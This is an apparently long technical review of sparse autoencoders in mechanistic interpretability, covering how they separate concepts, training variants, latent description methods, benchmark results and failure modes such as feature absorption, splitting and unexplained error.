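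The dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has dimensions. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the developers of the Qwen language models, includes dictionaries of about 80,000 latents for a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. These SAEs use at most 50 or 100 latents at each token.

### Why sparsity should separate concepts

Reconstruction alone can't identify concepts, because many different dictionaries rebuild the same activations equally well. The 45-degree rotation from the start of the report shows how the sparsity penalty favors one over another. Concept A lies along (0.71, 0.71) and concept B along (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both concepts. One dictionary consists of the neuron axes and their opposites, which are needed because latent values can't be negative. Another consists of the two concept directions.

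| Concepts present | Activation vector | Latent values with the neuron axes | L1 penalty | Latent values with the concept directions | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly, so they differ only in their penalty. The penalty is lower for the concept directions when A or B appears alone, and higher when they appear together. If the two concepts are equally common, the concept directions have the lower overall penalty as long as B appears in fewer than about 59% of the inputs that contain A. Above that, the mixed neurons have the lower penalty.

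The argument depends on the linear representation hypothesis, under which each active feature in the network adds its own fixed direction to the activation vector. Each feature must also be absent from most inputs, and the features must occur roughly independently, or at least not nearly always together.

Real networks violate some of these assumptions. Some networks arrange the days of the week in a circle, which has no single direction, so an SAE needs several latents to cover it. If two concepts nearly always appear together, using one latent for the pair gives a lower loss than using two separate ones. The loss rewards short descriptions of the data, but it doesn't measure meaning or how the rest of the network uses the activations. Experiments must therefore test whether those descriptions match the features that the network uses.

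### From image patches to language models

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of image elements that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few elements for each patch. Most of the elements they found were short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to the patterns that excite cells in the primary visual cortex. Their method, which they called sparse coding, later became a standard tool for finding hidden components in data, including the word senses that Arora and colleagues recovered from word embeddings.

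Classical sparse coding searches for the best combination of dictionary elements for each input, whereas an SAE computes a combination with a single matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing SAEs, partly because SAEs can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a search might be too powerful and recover features that the network can't extract. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own MLP layers, so it should find roughly the features that the next layer could extract.

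The simpler encoder makes mistakes that a search would avoid. Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE whose encoder reads along the triangle's three directions would lose the weaker of two active features, as the ReLU readout did. Different encoder directions can fix this for one pair of features, but not for all three pairs at once.

### Choosing latents without shrinking them

The L1 penalty also distorts the latents that the SAE uses. Suppose one latent should have the value v and all the others should be zero. If the SAE gives that latent the value f, the loss is (v − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = v − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a latent that should be 2 becomes 1.8, one that should be 0.3 becomes 0.1, and any that should be below 0.2 becomes 0. This underestimate is called shrinkage. Lowering λ reduces it but also allows more latents to become active.

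Shrinkage occurs because the L1 penalty affects both which latents are active and how strongly they activate. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split the encoder into two parts. One part selects the active latents, the other estimates their values, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. In tests on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs largely removed shrinkage and needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs to reconstruct the activations with similar accuracy.

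Gao and colleagues made a simpler change in 2024. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty. But it uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a dense technical phrase. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced later that year, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so k is only the average number of latents per input.

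JumpReLU SAEs instead give each latent its own threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. The table shows each rule applied to the same encoder outputs for three latents on two inputs. TopK and BatchTopK use k = 2, and the JumpReLU thresholds are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 |
| TopK | 2.0, 0.4, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0 |
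| BatchTopK | 2.0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0 |

With a threshold, training can penalise the number of active latents (called L0) instead of the sum of their values, which removes the cause of shrinkage. But training adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss, and a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents the same, so the penalty doesn't show which way to adjust the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with straight-through estimators, which replace the true slope with an approximate one. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately than gated and TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents.

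Some latents also stop activating on any input during training, which wastes part of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for these dead latents and reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. The Qwen team instead added a small extra term to the loss, and almost all of its finished SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents.

### Nested dictionaries

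A larger dictionary rebuilds activations better, but it may do so by replacing a general latent with many specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to keep the general latents. Bussmann and colleagues describe them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE has to rebuild the activation several times, using a longer initial part of the list each time:

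loss = Σₘ |x − (reconstruction from the first m latents)|² + other terms

For example, if m takes the values 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, latent 500 contributes to all three reconstructions and latent 10,000 only to the last. The first 1,000 latents must therefore give a reasonable approximation by themselves, which favours broad concepts such as punctuation or French text, while later latents can add the details.

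*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs as among the best at detecting concepts from a few latents and at removing a chosen concept. They still perform well as the dictionary grows, but separate training runs may produce different latents.

Most of these variants were designed to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active latents. This goal is easy to measure, but it differs from separating concepts. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi et al., 2025) tested SAEs on words with several senses and found that a better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity does not necessarily produce more monosemantic latents.

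### How latents get their descriptions

An SAE's latents are identified only by number, and there are usually too many to inspect by hand. Most projects describe them with a procedure that Bills and colleagues published in 2023 for neurons. A language model reads passages in which the latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. The model then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on each token of new passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

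Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that it was no help. A low score may mean that the latent mixes several concepts or that the model wrote a poor description. Language models of that period often missed patterns that depended on the previous or next token.

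The choice of test passages matters as much as the description. Bills and colleagues used a mixture of the strongest examples and random text. A sparse latent is inactive on nearly all random text, so this mainly tests whether the description can distinguish strong activations from zero. The text that activates a latent weakly can be quite different from the text that activates it strongly. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 98% of the tokens on which its activation is above 5 but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would overestimate how specific the latent is to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues therefore took half of their test passages from across the latent's whole range of activations.

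McDougall and colleagues replaced the numerical predictions with a yes-or-no question. The describing model receives passages that activate the latent and passages that do not, and writes a description. It then sorts new passages into the two kinds. By this test, latents that were active less often tended to be slightly easier to describe.

One can also start from a concept and look for its latent. *Qwen-Scope* describes a method that compares texts that have the property of interest with texts that don't, and selects the latents whose average activations differ most between the two sets. This is quicker when one already knows what to look for, but the selected latents are only associated with the property, and some may also respond to other things.

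All these methods describe what activates a latent, but researchers have to change its activation to find out what it does. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that responds to apostrophes, the model's prediction of the letter "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English, fell the most.

### The first demonstrations

In 2023, two groups independently showed that SAEs could find interpretable latents in language models. Cunningham and colleagues built on an earlier report by Sharkey and colleagues and worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They compared the description scores of 150 latents with those of the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and components from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

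The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the other methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers. They also note that the features there may be more complex and easier to explain by their effects on the output, which the describing model had no access to.

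They also tested whether the latents isolate the information behind a particular answer. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Alice gave a snack to" after reading one that mentioned Alice and Bob. They ran the model on the same text with Bob's name changed to Vanessa, then copied latent values from that run into the original one, a few at a time. They had to copy fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the changed text. With the sparsest dictionaries, however, reconstruction errors limited how close the predictions could get.

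Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, including the one that responds to both Korean text and citations. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely. From their analysis of that dictionary, they excluded 168 dead latents and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples.

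One of the researchers then rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged 412 sets of examples, covering 162 latents and neurons, with each set drawn from a different part of the activation range. The score reflected how specific his explanation was and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not even guess what the typical neuron represented.

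The difference is large, but it rests on the judgement of one person, an author of the study. Latents also scored higher than neurons in automated tests. The language model Claude received a description based on what activated a latent or neuron, then had to decide whether that latent or neuron made a particular token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful evidence because the SAE had learned only from activations, without information about their effects on the output.

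The Arabic latent captures a concept that could be missed by looking at single neurons. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. The latent's direction combines at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations match the latent's most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE for a second model, trained from different random weights, contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first, which makes it less likely that the Arabic latent was an accident of one training run.

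Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the latents captured by replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, and their largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. The remaining error could still contain many rare features, because each would affect the average only slightly.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures. When the researchers held its activation at many times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The study showed that the method could work on a large model and that changing a latent could change the model's behaviour. It did not show that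 the dictionary was complete, and McDougall and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs entirely miss some features that larger SAEs capture.

### Do latents separate concepts better than neurons?

More recently, Fereidouni and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with the model's original activations more systematically. They used their separability score, which is higher when concepts overlap less. Their baseline units were coordinates of the model's hidden state, not MLP neurons.

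| Texts | Original activations | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

For two equally common groups, a score of 0.7 means their averages are about two standard deviations apart, roughly twice the distance for 0.35. The typical latent therefore separates the concepts better than the typical coordinate, but the concepts still overlap a lot. The scoring rule also somewhat favors SAEs, because a latent that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, and a rarely active latent may meet that condition by chance. Consistent with this, a 16,000-latent SAE with more latents active at once scored lower on all five datasets.

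The same study tested whether better separation makes a concept easier to erase. The erasure method reduces each activation according to the probability that it came from that concept. On the news articles, applying this method to the original activations lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on the target topic and by about 1 point on the others. Applying it in the 65,000-latent SAE lowered accuracy by 62 points on the target topic and by 2 points on the others, and raised perplexity less.

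Ablating whole latents worked much worse. On parts of speech, it lowered accuracy by 68 points on both the target and the others, as one would expect if the latents most active for nouns are also active for verbs. Many latents are evidently still mixed, and interventions have to take their activation ranges into account.

In a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, erasing news topics was again more selective in the SAE than in the original activations, but it again raised perplexity more, by 4.2 compared with 0.2. Fereidouni and colleagues made all their changes just before the model's output, so the results may not apply to earlier layers.

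*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used human judgments instead of a calculated score. The researchers recruited 481 participants online and tested them on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a neuron or dictionary direction, nine contrasting images and two new ones. Participants chose the new image that matched the strongly activating set, so guessing would be right half the time.

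In the first experiment, participants were right 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for dictionary directions. But they could sometimes answer from the subject of the pictures alone, for example when every contrasting image showed a monkey, so the researchers then chose contrasting images from similar categories. For ResNet50, accuracy was then 76.2% for neurons and 85.1% for dictionary directions, an error rate more than a third lower. For VGG16, accuracy was 77.1% for neurons and 81.5% for dictionary directions. Dictionary directions from deeper layers were easier to recognise, but neurons showed no reliable trend with depth.

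This is much broader evidence than one researcher's ratings, but it does not test SAEs directly. Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, which, like an SAE, rebuilds activations as sums of learned directions. For each neuron, they learned ten directions from the 300 images that most excited it and tested the direction that was most often the strongest. The study therefore shows that one can usually find a clearer direction near a given neuron, but Colin and colleagues leave to future work whether a dictionary for a whole layer would be equally clear. They also say that the control for subject matter was only partly successful.

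People have since judged SAE latents in vision models too. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) tested how well participants could predict where in a new image a latent would be active. Latents from models trained on labelled images were consistently easier to predict than latents from models trained without labels. How easily people can interpret an SAE's latents therefore depends partly on how the underlying network was trained.

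### Open dictionaries

Researchers no longer have to train their own SAEs, which is expensive for a large model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of its dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and some for the residual stream have a million. The SAEs use JumpReLU thresholds and, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training to find more useful concepts.

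The loss for these SAEs has two further terms. One pulls the number of active latents towards a chosen target, between 10 and 150 per token. The other penalises latents that are active too often. When this penalty was strong enough, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat versions of the models, McDougall and colleagues continued training the same SAEs on conversations instead of starting again.

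*Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The Qwen team presents these SAEs as tools for developing models as well as studying them. In one example, a model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese text and suppressed it, which kept the answer in English. In another, activating a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a modern story. These selected examples show that some latents are useful controls, but not how many.

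McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still have no agreed way to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. They suggest testing SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks, and say they are less excited about research into new SAE designs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as SAEs.

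## Where sparse autoencoders get concepts wrong

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's activations accurately using few active units, and the features that do this best may differ from the ones the network uses. Shi and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the network's features are at right angles to each other, so a sparse autoencoder can misidentify features in a network without superposition.

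### Latents with gaps

Some concepts imply others. Every dog is an animal, and the word "short" always starts with S. In such pairs, the general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child. For example, the parent might lie along (1, 0) and the child along (0, 1), each with the value 1 when active. An SAE could then learn one latent for each feature, or it could learn a parent latent and a merged latent along (0.71, 0.71).

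| Features present | Activation vector | Parent and child latents | L1 penalty | Parent and merged latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly, but the merged one has the lower penalty. Independent concepts would also need latents for the inputs where each appears alone, but the child never appears without its parent, so the merged dictionary still covers every input. The penalty is lower only if the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. An encoder can do this by reading the parent latent along (1, −1), which gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 for both. A latent that appears to detect words starting with S then detects all of them except "short". Chanin and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and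 called it absorption.

Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents doesn't help prevent absorption, because the merged dictionary uses one latent where the unmerged one uses two. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *C2R* that both L1 and TopK favour absorption for two features at right angles if the two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well. This condition holds when the parent has the value 2 and the child 1, in which case the parent latent stays partly active and the L1 penalty is 2.41 instead of 3. It fails when the child is stronger than the parent, because no non-negative combination of the parent and merged latents gives the right vector, so absorption causes some error.

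Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. According to Shi and colleagues, one latent agreed well with a linear probe for words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average for the wrong letters, by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, so that latent evidently carried the information about the letter S.

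This is good evidence, but it covers only one latent in one dictionary. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, and it was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate depends on three hand-set thresholds, and the test covers only spelling. Absorption is also hard to notice in ordinary use, because the inputs that activate the parent latent most strongly still fit the concept. It shows up only in inputs where the latent should activate but doesn't, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on the latent to detect the concept.

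### Splitting and composition

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces a general latent with several narrow ones. This happens often. For example, commas, full stops and question marks may get separate latents in place of one for punctuation. Suppose commas produce the vector (1, 0.2) and full stops produce (1, −0.2). The first number represents what they share as punctuation, and the second distinguishes them.

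| Dictionary | Squared error | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for punctuation | 0.04 | 1 |
| Punctuation, plus two latents for the difference | 0 | 1.2 |
| One latent for commas and one for full stops | 0 | 1.02 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but the one without a general latent has a lower training loss. With enough latents and a small enough sparsity penalty, the SAE therefore learns no latent for "punctuation", even if that is the feature the network uses.

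Makelov and colleagues showed in 2025 that a feature can split into narrower latents even when the data contains no finer features. Cunningham and colleagues had treated narrower latents as a more detailed view of the network when they found several context-specific ones for apostrophes. Makelov and colleagues used data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the right number of features was two. A dictionary of 1,000 latents, constructed at random, still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalty weights up to about 7. In GPT-2 small, they found a simple two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

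The sparsity penalty also favours latents for combinations of concepts, a failure called composition. If "red" and "triangle" lie at right angles, the penalty for a red triangle is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a single "red triangle" latent, the same reduction as in absorption. Unlike in absorption, red things need not be triangles, so the SAE needs other latents for red squares and blue triangles, which a wide dictionary has room for. Five colours and five shapes need ten latents if the SAE represents them separately and 25 if it represents every combination, but the larger dictionary activates only one latent per object instead of two.

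To measure how far SAE latents are made of simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary instead of on activations. The second SAE had only 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction, yet it explained 55% of the directions' variance. Many of the first SAE's latents therefore seem to share parts. The result doesn't show that the network treats those parts as separate features, because the test didn't use activations or change the model's behaviour. A network could have a single "red triangle" feature even if its direction can be split into "red" and "triangle".

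### Too few latents

An SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, an error that Chanin and colleagues named hedging in 2025. Suppose an SAE has only one latent, and half of the inputs that contain feature A also contain feature B, which never appears alone. A lies along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1), both with the value 1. If we ignore the constant vector that the decoder adds, a latent along A leaves an average squared error of 0.5 on these inputs, because it does not capture B. A latent along (0.85, 0.53) leaves only 0.19, so the SAE learns this blend, which matches neither feature. Hedging comes from minimizing the reconstruction error, so changing the sparsity penalty does not remove the cause.

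The number of active latents allowed per input also matters. Shi and colleagues report that, in later work, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing too few produced mixtures of correlated features, while allowing too many produced other degenerate mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that many commonly used SAEs allow too few.

Widening the dictionary therefore reduces one failure but increases another. In SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, increasing dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and descriptions for every design but made absorption worse for all except Matryoshka SAEs. A blended latent can also be correct. When the storage toy model was short of room, it merged features that always occurred together, so an SAE that found the merged direction would be describing that network accurately.

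### Different runs, different latents

If SAEs found the network's own features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. How much the runs agree depends on the training method and the definition of a match. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents, starting from different random weights. In the first dictionary, 94% of the latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent in the second. That is far more agreement than chance would give, but the threshold is lenient because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the rotation example, a rotation of that size turned two clean neurons into mixed ones.

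Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that TopK SAEs can be especially sensitive to their starting weights. The training objective also matters. Braun and colleagues found that dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's output differed between runs, while those trained to rebuild the activations were stable. The archetypal SAE had a reputation for stability, but Brzozowski and Chung traced this in 2026 to runs that began from identical dictionaries. When the runs had independent starting points, its constraint did not make them more similar.

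In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues studied what the unstable latents contain and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. Shi and colleagues report that the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns and had little effect individually, but as a group they occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. The runs had apparently captured the same information but divided it among different directions, much as different coordinate axes can describe the same plane.

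Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. Leask and colleagues took the latents from a larger dictionary that had no close match in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. Its mean squared error fell by about 10%, so it had been missing information. Yet the test with the second SAE suggested that latents in large dictionaries are often combinations, so neither size gives a canonical list of features. A finding about one latent is therefore known to hold only in its own dictionary until someone has checked it in another.

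### The unexplained remainder

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. In Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in activations unexplained.

A larger dictionary helps, but with diminishing returns. Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B as

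unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The formula never falls below 18.6% for any dictionary size, though that limit is extrapolated, not proven. One possible explanation is that activations contain a part with no sparse structure. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors, which also lack sparse structure, and found that extra latents reduced the error very slowly. If real activations include a dense part like this, no practical dictionary will capture it.

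Other parts of the error have more ordinary causes, such as shrinkage, dead latents, encoder mistakes and features too rare to be worth a latent. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the error from the activation with a single linear map, which would be hard if the error were pure noise. Across dictionaries, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance in an average coordinate. A similar regression explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Large dictionaries also had high error on the same tokens as small ones. As the dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank and the rest stayed about the same size, so adding latents seems to fix only some of the problem.

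The share of variance an SAE leaves unexplained is a poor guide to how much the missing part matters, because variance and influence on the output can differ greatly. Braun and colleagues found a dictionary with 593 latents devoted to one high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the output used only two latents for that direction. Low-variance components with large effects are more worrying. In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a component with only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector had most of the effect. Swapping that component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector. The experiment did not test whether SAEs miss this component, but it shows that a small unexplained remainder could matter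 a lot.

### Features that are not single directions

An SAE can split a feature that has no single direction into several separate latents. Some networks, for example, store the days of the week around a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, one in each direction along the two axes, can rebuild every day exactly, with an average L1 penalty of 1.27. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, also rebuild them exactly, but with a penalty of 1 and only one latent active at a time, so the loss is lower with seven. Each of these latents is easy to describe, but nothing in the dictionary indicates that they form a single circle or what order they come in.

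There is some evidence that such circles affect the network's output. Engels and colleagues copied the circular part of the activations from one prompt into another in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and this reproduced most of the effect of copying the whole layer. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 problems about days correctly, so a circle's presence does not show that the model computes with it. Some circles may come from correlated one-dimensional features, as in Prieto and colleagues' toy network. In that case, twelve latents, one for each month, would correctly represent the underlying features.

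Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs represent curved features in Llama-3.1-8B. They distinguished three outcomes. In the most useful one, a small group of latents together spans the curve. In shattering, separate latents detect neighbouring pieces of the curve, and in dilution, many latents detect overlapping pieces. With five SAE designs, the reconstruction of a curve kept improving long after the number of latents exceeded the curve's number of dimensions, which points to dilution. When the feature was the year, most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the final digit. The researchers could partly recover the group of latents for each feature by checking which latents were active together. This method separated colours, days and temperatures, but comparing the latents' directions did not.

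A single latent sometimes cannot detect a concept even when the concept lies on a straight line. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when the active region of a ReLU latent can match it. Suppose a layer represents temperature along one direction, from cold through mild to hot. One latent can detect "hot", because a single boundary separates it from the rest, but not "mild", which has other temperatures on both sides. Two latents can detect "mild" if one is active for everything warmer than cold, the other is active for everything cooler than hot, and we require both to be active. But no set of latents that must all be active can pick out "cold or hot", because any region formed this way that contains both ends also contains the middle.

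Zhang and colleagues proved that one latent can separate a concept if and only if the smallest convex region around the concept does not touch the smallest convex region around all other inputs. When several latents separate the concept by all being active together, the concept's convex region only has to contain none of the other inputs. These results assume a finite number of concepts, each occupying a closed and bounded region, and they allow the encoder's weights to take any values. They establish which latents could exist, but training may not find them. They also don't apply to TopK latents, because the regions where those are active depend on competition from other latents.

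### Attempts at repair

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. In the parent-and-child example, suppose the parent latent is in the first group and the child latent is in a later one. When both features are present, the squared error of the first reconstruction is 2 if the parent latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. The extra error can outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty from keeping the parent latent inactive.

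Jin and colleagues took a different approach, which they call cross-sample consistency. An ordinary sparsity penalty treats each input separately. They add a penalty that squares a latent's values over a batch of inputs, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose the parent is present in ten inputs and the child in two of them, always with the value 1. The batch penalty is √10 + √2 = 4.58 with separate latents and √8 + √4 = 4.83 with absorption, so it favours separate latents. The L1 penalty favours absorption, at 10.83 compared with 12.

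If the child were present in more than half of the parent's inputs, the batch penalty would favour absorption too. Jin and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if the parent's activity without the child is large enough compared with the child's activity. Of the 4,555 pairs they checked in their trained SAEs, 88.1% met this condition. To avoid merging unrelated latents, they apply the penalty only between a latent and its nearest neighbour, and weight it by the square of the cosine between their directions. The penalty doesn't affect latents at right angles, but it could still harm two distinct features with similar directions.

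The table below compares autoencoder designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each design has about 65,000 latents, with roughly 100 active per token, and was trained five times. OrtSAE, by Korznikov and colleagues, penalises latents for having similar directions, regardless of how active they are. "Splitting" is the number of latents needed to detect a first letter. "Similarity" is the average cosine between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's, a rough measure of composition. Lower is better for splitting, similarity and absorption. The last column measures how well reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, with a maximum of 1.

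| SAE | Absorption | Splitting | Similarity | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| Cross-sample consistency | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

Cross-sample consistency reduces absorption by about two thirds compared with its BatchTopK baseline, without worsening reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE has only about half as much absorption as cross-sample consistency, but is slightly less accurate. Cross-sample consistency's advantage over OrtSAE is uncertain, because absorption varied by about 0.02 between runs of each method.

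Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can be active only when its parent is. This rules out absorption between the two, because turning off the parent would also turn off the child. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each level must reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it. During training, the algorithm periodically moves dead latents to parents that are very active or reconstruct their inputs poorly.

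Two latents can be wrongly paired as parent and child if the only test is that the parent is active whenever the child is. One latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", passed this test as the parent of a latent that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to align with a probe trained to detect the child's concept. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had many more pairs that met both conditions than other designs did. They roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, were slightly worse on composition, and reconstructed the activations better. However, many of their latents were dead, and some of their assigned pairs still failed the alignment test.

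Distilled Matryoshka SAEs are mainly a response to the disagreement between runs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* starts from a trained SAE and ranks the latents in its first group by their estimated effect on the model's next-token loss. It keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect, copies their encoder directions into a new SAE, freezes those directions and trains everything else from scratch. After seven rounds of this procedure, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections.

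New SAEs built around these 197 directions had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on a test of changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others. However, their latents were harder to describe when very few could be active. Training drove latents with random frozen directions towards zero activity, while latents with the selected directions stayed in use, which supports the selection method. These SAEs agree partly because they share frozen encoder directions. Their thresholds and decoder directions can still change, so a latent with the same encoder direction may behave differently in another SAE.

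### What can be proved

Klindt and colleagues argued in 2026 that sparse coding can, in principle, recover the true features from activations alone. Their argument combines compressed sensing with identifiability theory, which studies when data determine their hidden causes uniquely. It requires sparse features and a method that finds the sparsest explanation. An SAE's encoder only approximates that search.

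In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that an actual SAE training algorithm can recover the true features under certain assumptions. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most s features, each with a fixed direction and a non-negative value. For example, a sentence about a burglary might combine "muddy footprint" and "broken window". The number of features can exceed the number of dimensions, but can grow only polynomially with it. Many sets of features could produce the same data, so the theory also needs conditions that make the right set identifiable.

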